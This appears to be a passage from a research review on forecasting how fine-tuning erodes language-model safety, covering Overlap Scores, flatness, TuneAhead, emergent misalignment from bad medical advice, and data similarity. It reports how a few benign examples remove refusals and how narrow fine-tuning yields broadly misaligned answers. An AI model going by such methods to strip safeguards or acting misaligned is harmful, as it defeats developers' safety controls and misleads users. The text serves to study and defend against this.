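When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to the openly harmful one, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca examples, however, didn't clearly differ from the benign datasets. With LoRA, the scores had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer, Lee and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes overlap with the original Fisher matrix less reliable.

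The exception matters because anyone reading the data would have been wary of bad medical advice. A forecast would have been most useful for the selected Alpaca examples, which look harmless but seriously damaged both models. The mathematics dataset did nearly as much damage to Qwen as those examples did, yet the paper counts it among the benign datasets with low overlap.

Another simple way to forecast is to assume that a dataset will affect one model much as it affected another. When all the weights are trained, ranking the datasets by their effect on Qwen gives the correct order for Llama in 16 of the 21 pairs. The paper plots the Overlap Scores but gives no rank correlation to compare with this result.

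Compression may have hidden some of the signal. Reducing vectors to 4,096 random dimensions adds an error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, to the cosine between them. If the true cosine between an update and the safety gradients is smaller than that, the score mostly reflects the update's length. Ranking the datasets by update length alone would show whether the Fisher matrix adds anything.

The score also can't be computed until fine-tuning is over, because d doesn't exist before then, although Springer, Lee and colleagues say that it needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix computed in advance. By that point the developer has paid for the training and could just send the model the 520 requests. Using an update from a short trial run instead would make the score a real forecast, but under the team's quartic law, early updates might show little of the later drift.

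### Forecasts from gradients

The experiment includes one real forecast. Earlier researchers had selected the Alpaca examples by matching their gradients to those of harmful examples in another model, Llama-2-7B-chat. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, these examples were more damaging than random ones from the same dataset, with a harmfulness of 3.70 against 1.76 in Llama and 3.68 against 2.92 in Qwen. With LoRA, the selection made no useful difference in Llama. Like gradient agreement in the backdoor experiments, this predictor uses only slopes, not curvature.

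*Follow the Gradient* (2026) makes the approach practical for large datasets. It computes gradients in only the last four blocks of the network, and processed 939,343 training examples this way in about an hour on eight GPUs. It found possible sources of harm in data that looked benign, such as records of failed tool calls.

Gradients can help rank datasets, but a low score doesn't make data safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* used two gradient-based methods to choose the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety, and fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on them. Attacks still succeeded 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. In one of the six comparisons, the supposedly safer examples did more damage than the random ones.

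### A forecast after 100 steps

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) forecast the results of fine-tuning before the full training run. For each combination of dataset and training settings, they ran LoRA fine-tuning for 100 steps. They then trained a decision-tree model to predict the final accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14 measurements of the dataset and ten of the trial run.

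One of the ten trial measurements is flatness. Luo and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights at the end of the trial and average the rise in loss over several draws, which gives the average-case sharpness on the new fine-tuning data.

The dataset contains over 1,300 complete runs of Qwen2.5-7B, of which 370 were held out for testing. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in percentage points of MMLU accuracy.

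| Basis of the forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| All 24 measurements | 1.47 |
| Results from smaller models | 2.11 |
| Slope of the trial's loss curve | 3.33 |
| The ten trial measurements | 3.38 |
| The 14 dataset measurements | 3.50 |

TuneAhead seems mostly to predict forgetting, although it is presented as a way to predict the success of fine-tuning. Only 2.9% of the held-out runs ended with an MMLU score above 70%, whereas the same Qwen model scored 74% before fine-tuning in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. The two studies may have run the test differently, but most of the TuneAhead runs evidently lost general knowledge. TuneAhead forecast that loss to within about 1.5 points, which is impressive.

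It is less clear how much flatness contributed. Luo and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs, and found that flatness and the stability of the training loss mattered most. SHAP describes how the fitted predictor used flatness, but not how much worse it would do without it. If two measurements carry the same information, the predictor may rely on one yet do almost as well when it is removed. The main ablations remove all the trial measurements or all the dataset measurements at once, so they don't isolate the effect of flatness. The slope of the loss curve alone also did slightly better than the full set of ten trial measurements, which includes that slope and flatness.

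Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. By Luo and colleagues' formula, a smaller value means a flatter landscape. But they call their example of a failed run, which has a value of 0.408, too sharp, and they say successful runs cluster around 0.6. Either they reversed the scale at some point, or the failed run was flatter than the successful ones.

A version for safety would need to predict a different target, such as the final refusal rate. Ideally, it would also measure sharpness on refusals as well as on the new task. It would need many completed runs for each base model. With 400 runs of Llama-3-8B, the error on MMLU rose to 5.02 points.

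The trial run might also make such a predictor unnecessary. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, about 25 steps of full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples destroyed most refusals. A developer who has run 100 steps could test the refusals at that point. A forecast based on flatness would have to do better than that test, most plausibly in slower cases such as LoRA.

### Narrow and general harm

The studies above tried to predict how much damage fine-tuning would do. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) instead compared two ways of learning the same harmful behavior to see which one training would settle on. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. This spread to general questions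 is called emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on insecure code can also produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a later version, presented at the ICLR conference.

They wanted a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't work. When one-sixth of the data was bad advice, the model became generally misaligned. When they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded by minimizing

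L_medical + β · KL

L_medical is the loss on the bad medical advice. KL is the divergence from the original chat model's answers on other topics, and β sets its weight. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways. They repeated the comparison for a single vector added to the model's activations and for LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32.

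1. **Efficiency.** They scaled each solution up and down and recorded L_medical. The general solution reached a lower loss, typically with smaller weights.
2. **Noise.** They replaced the learned weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and perpendicular to x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased.
3. **Continued training.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and kept training on the bad medical advice. The model became generally misaligned.

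The more noise-tolerant solution lasted, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. This is the closest existing test of whether stability determines which behavior lasts, but this general solution also had a lower loss, which is enough to explain why training moved toward it.

The third test doesn't require any difference in curvature. At a minimum of the combined loss, the two gradients cancel:

∇L_medical = −β ∇KL

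Unless both gradients are zero, L_medical still has a slope at the narrow solution, so removing the penalty lets the model move away regardless of how curved the loss is there. The result therefore shows that the penalty was holding the model in place, but not that the narrow solution was sharp.

The noise test may also confuse the effect of curvature with that of weight size. If the noise y is as long as the weight vector x, as the formula suggests, a solution with larger weights receives more noise. Doubling the weights at the same curvature would quadruple the rise in loss. The narrow solution usually needed larger weights, so some of its fragility may come from their size. Adding noise of the same absolute length to both solutions would separate the two effects.

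The general solution was also not flat in every sense. Its answers diverged from the chat model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions, although its weights were smaller. The formula KL ≈ ½dᵀFd implies that the model's outputs are more than twice as sensitive along the general solution's direction, though it may be inaccurate for changes this large. This suggests that a behavior can tolerate random noise and still be easy to add or remove by moving the weights in the right direction.

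Soligo, Turner and colleagues found incidentally that some models trained with a weaker KL penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the learned weights were scaled up. The ordinary test had missed a tendency that was already there. Scaling the weights requires no further training, so developers could use it to look for harmful behavior that a little more fine-tuning might bring out.

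*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of this picture. The researchers tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task, but found no strong alternative that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. They also showed that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This method forecasts particular behaviors without using the loss landscape.

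Neither of these experiments shows whether general misalignment would survive unrelated training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behavior. A better test of persistence would be to fine-tune the narrow and general models on the same harmless data, with answers of matched length, and track how quickly each stopped giving bad medical advice.

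### Similarity between datasets

Several explanations of safety loss don't rely on flatness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some of them, including the idea that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Another is that fine-tuning does more damage when its data resembles the data used for safety training.

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tested the similarity explanation by varying the safety data. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that were similar to a later fine-tuning dataset, dissimilar to it, or chosen at random. They measured similarity by the cosine between the model's internal activations on the safety examples and on the fine-tuning examples. After the later fine-tuning, attack success was up to 10.33% higher for models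 whose safety data resembled the fine-tuning data.

This meets the timing requirement, because a developer can calculate similarity before fine-tuning. It is also stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the similarity themselves. But the effect is modest, considering that 100 benign examples can raise attack success from zero to over 80%. Choosing similar examples also changes the topics the safety data covers, which could affect how well the model refuses.

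The same study found that 100 examples from a cluster of similar Alpaca questions did more damage to Llama-2-7B-chat than 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data (56.3% harmful answers against 40.7%). The researchers wanted to know whether the damage came from similarity within the dataset or from the list format that many of the damaging examples shared, but they chose a cluster of list questions, so the result can't separate the two. Clusters with other formats would be a better test.

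Data similarity and curvature may not be separate explanations. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is δvᵀ, where v is the layer's input and δ is the error signal coming back from the output. The overlap between the gradients of a fine-tuning example and a safety example is then

(δ₁ · δ₂)(v₁ · v₂)

The second factor measures how similar the two inputs are inside the network. If it is zero, a gradient step on the fine-tuning example doesn't change this layer's output for the safety example. The Overlap Score averages the squares of such overlaps, using the whole update instead of the fine-tuning gradient. Similar data should therefore tend to raise the score. The first factor also matters, because two similar inputs can require changes in unrelated directions.

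### Safety as routing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that safety training teaches a model's last layers to route harmful requests to a refusal, without removing the harmful knowledge. Benign fine-tuning then disrupts this routing but leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact.

Its measurements give reason not to forecast from flatness alone. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 extra refusals reduced the top eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix about a hundredfold in most layers. If curvature along the fine-tuning update had fallen as much, the weights could have moved ten times as far for the same second-order damage. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, attack success rose from 0% to 59.6%, compared with a rise from 6.2% to 75.4% without the extra refusals. Qwen2.5-7B ended up slightly less safe with the extra refusals than without them. Some of the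 apparent flatness may again just reflect the model's confidence.

To find where the damage occurred, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence of where the damage began, because that output almost directly determines the next word and so would reflect changes made in any layer. Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect, which suggests that the later layers contributed much of the damage.

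The account predicts that refusals should disappear before knowledge does. This happened in Qwen, where attack success rose to between 64% and 72% while MMLU accuracy fell by only three to five points. The contrast was weaker in Llama. In the model with 10,000 extra refusals, MMLU accuracy fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about 40% of its accuracy above chance.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The researchers removed some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on sequences produced by the remaining rules. The models soon stopped showing the old behavior, but the internal information behind it deteriorated only after much longer training. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it predicts that a behavior will disappear from the model's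 answers or that the model will lose the information needed to bring it back, since flatness might predict one and not the other.

None of these studies compares flatness with data similarity or routing as forecasts for the same fine-tuning runs. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue that overlap between datasets can't explain the damage, but their experiment doesn't measure similarity. Their seven datasets would be a good starting point. After a ten-step trial on each, a researcher could record the length of the update, the curvature of the loss on refusals along the update, the similarity of the data to the safety data, and the change in the log odds of refusing. The full runs would then show which measurement best ranked the datasets by final harmfulness. The comparison would need many more than seven datasets, because several predictors could rank so few in nearly the same order.
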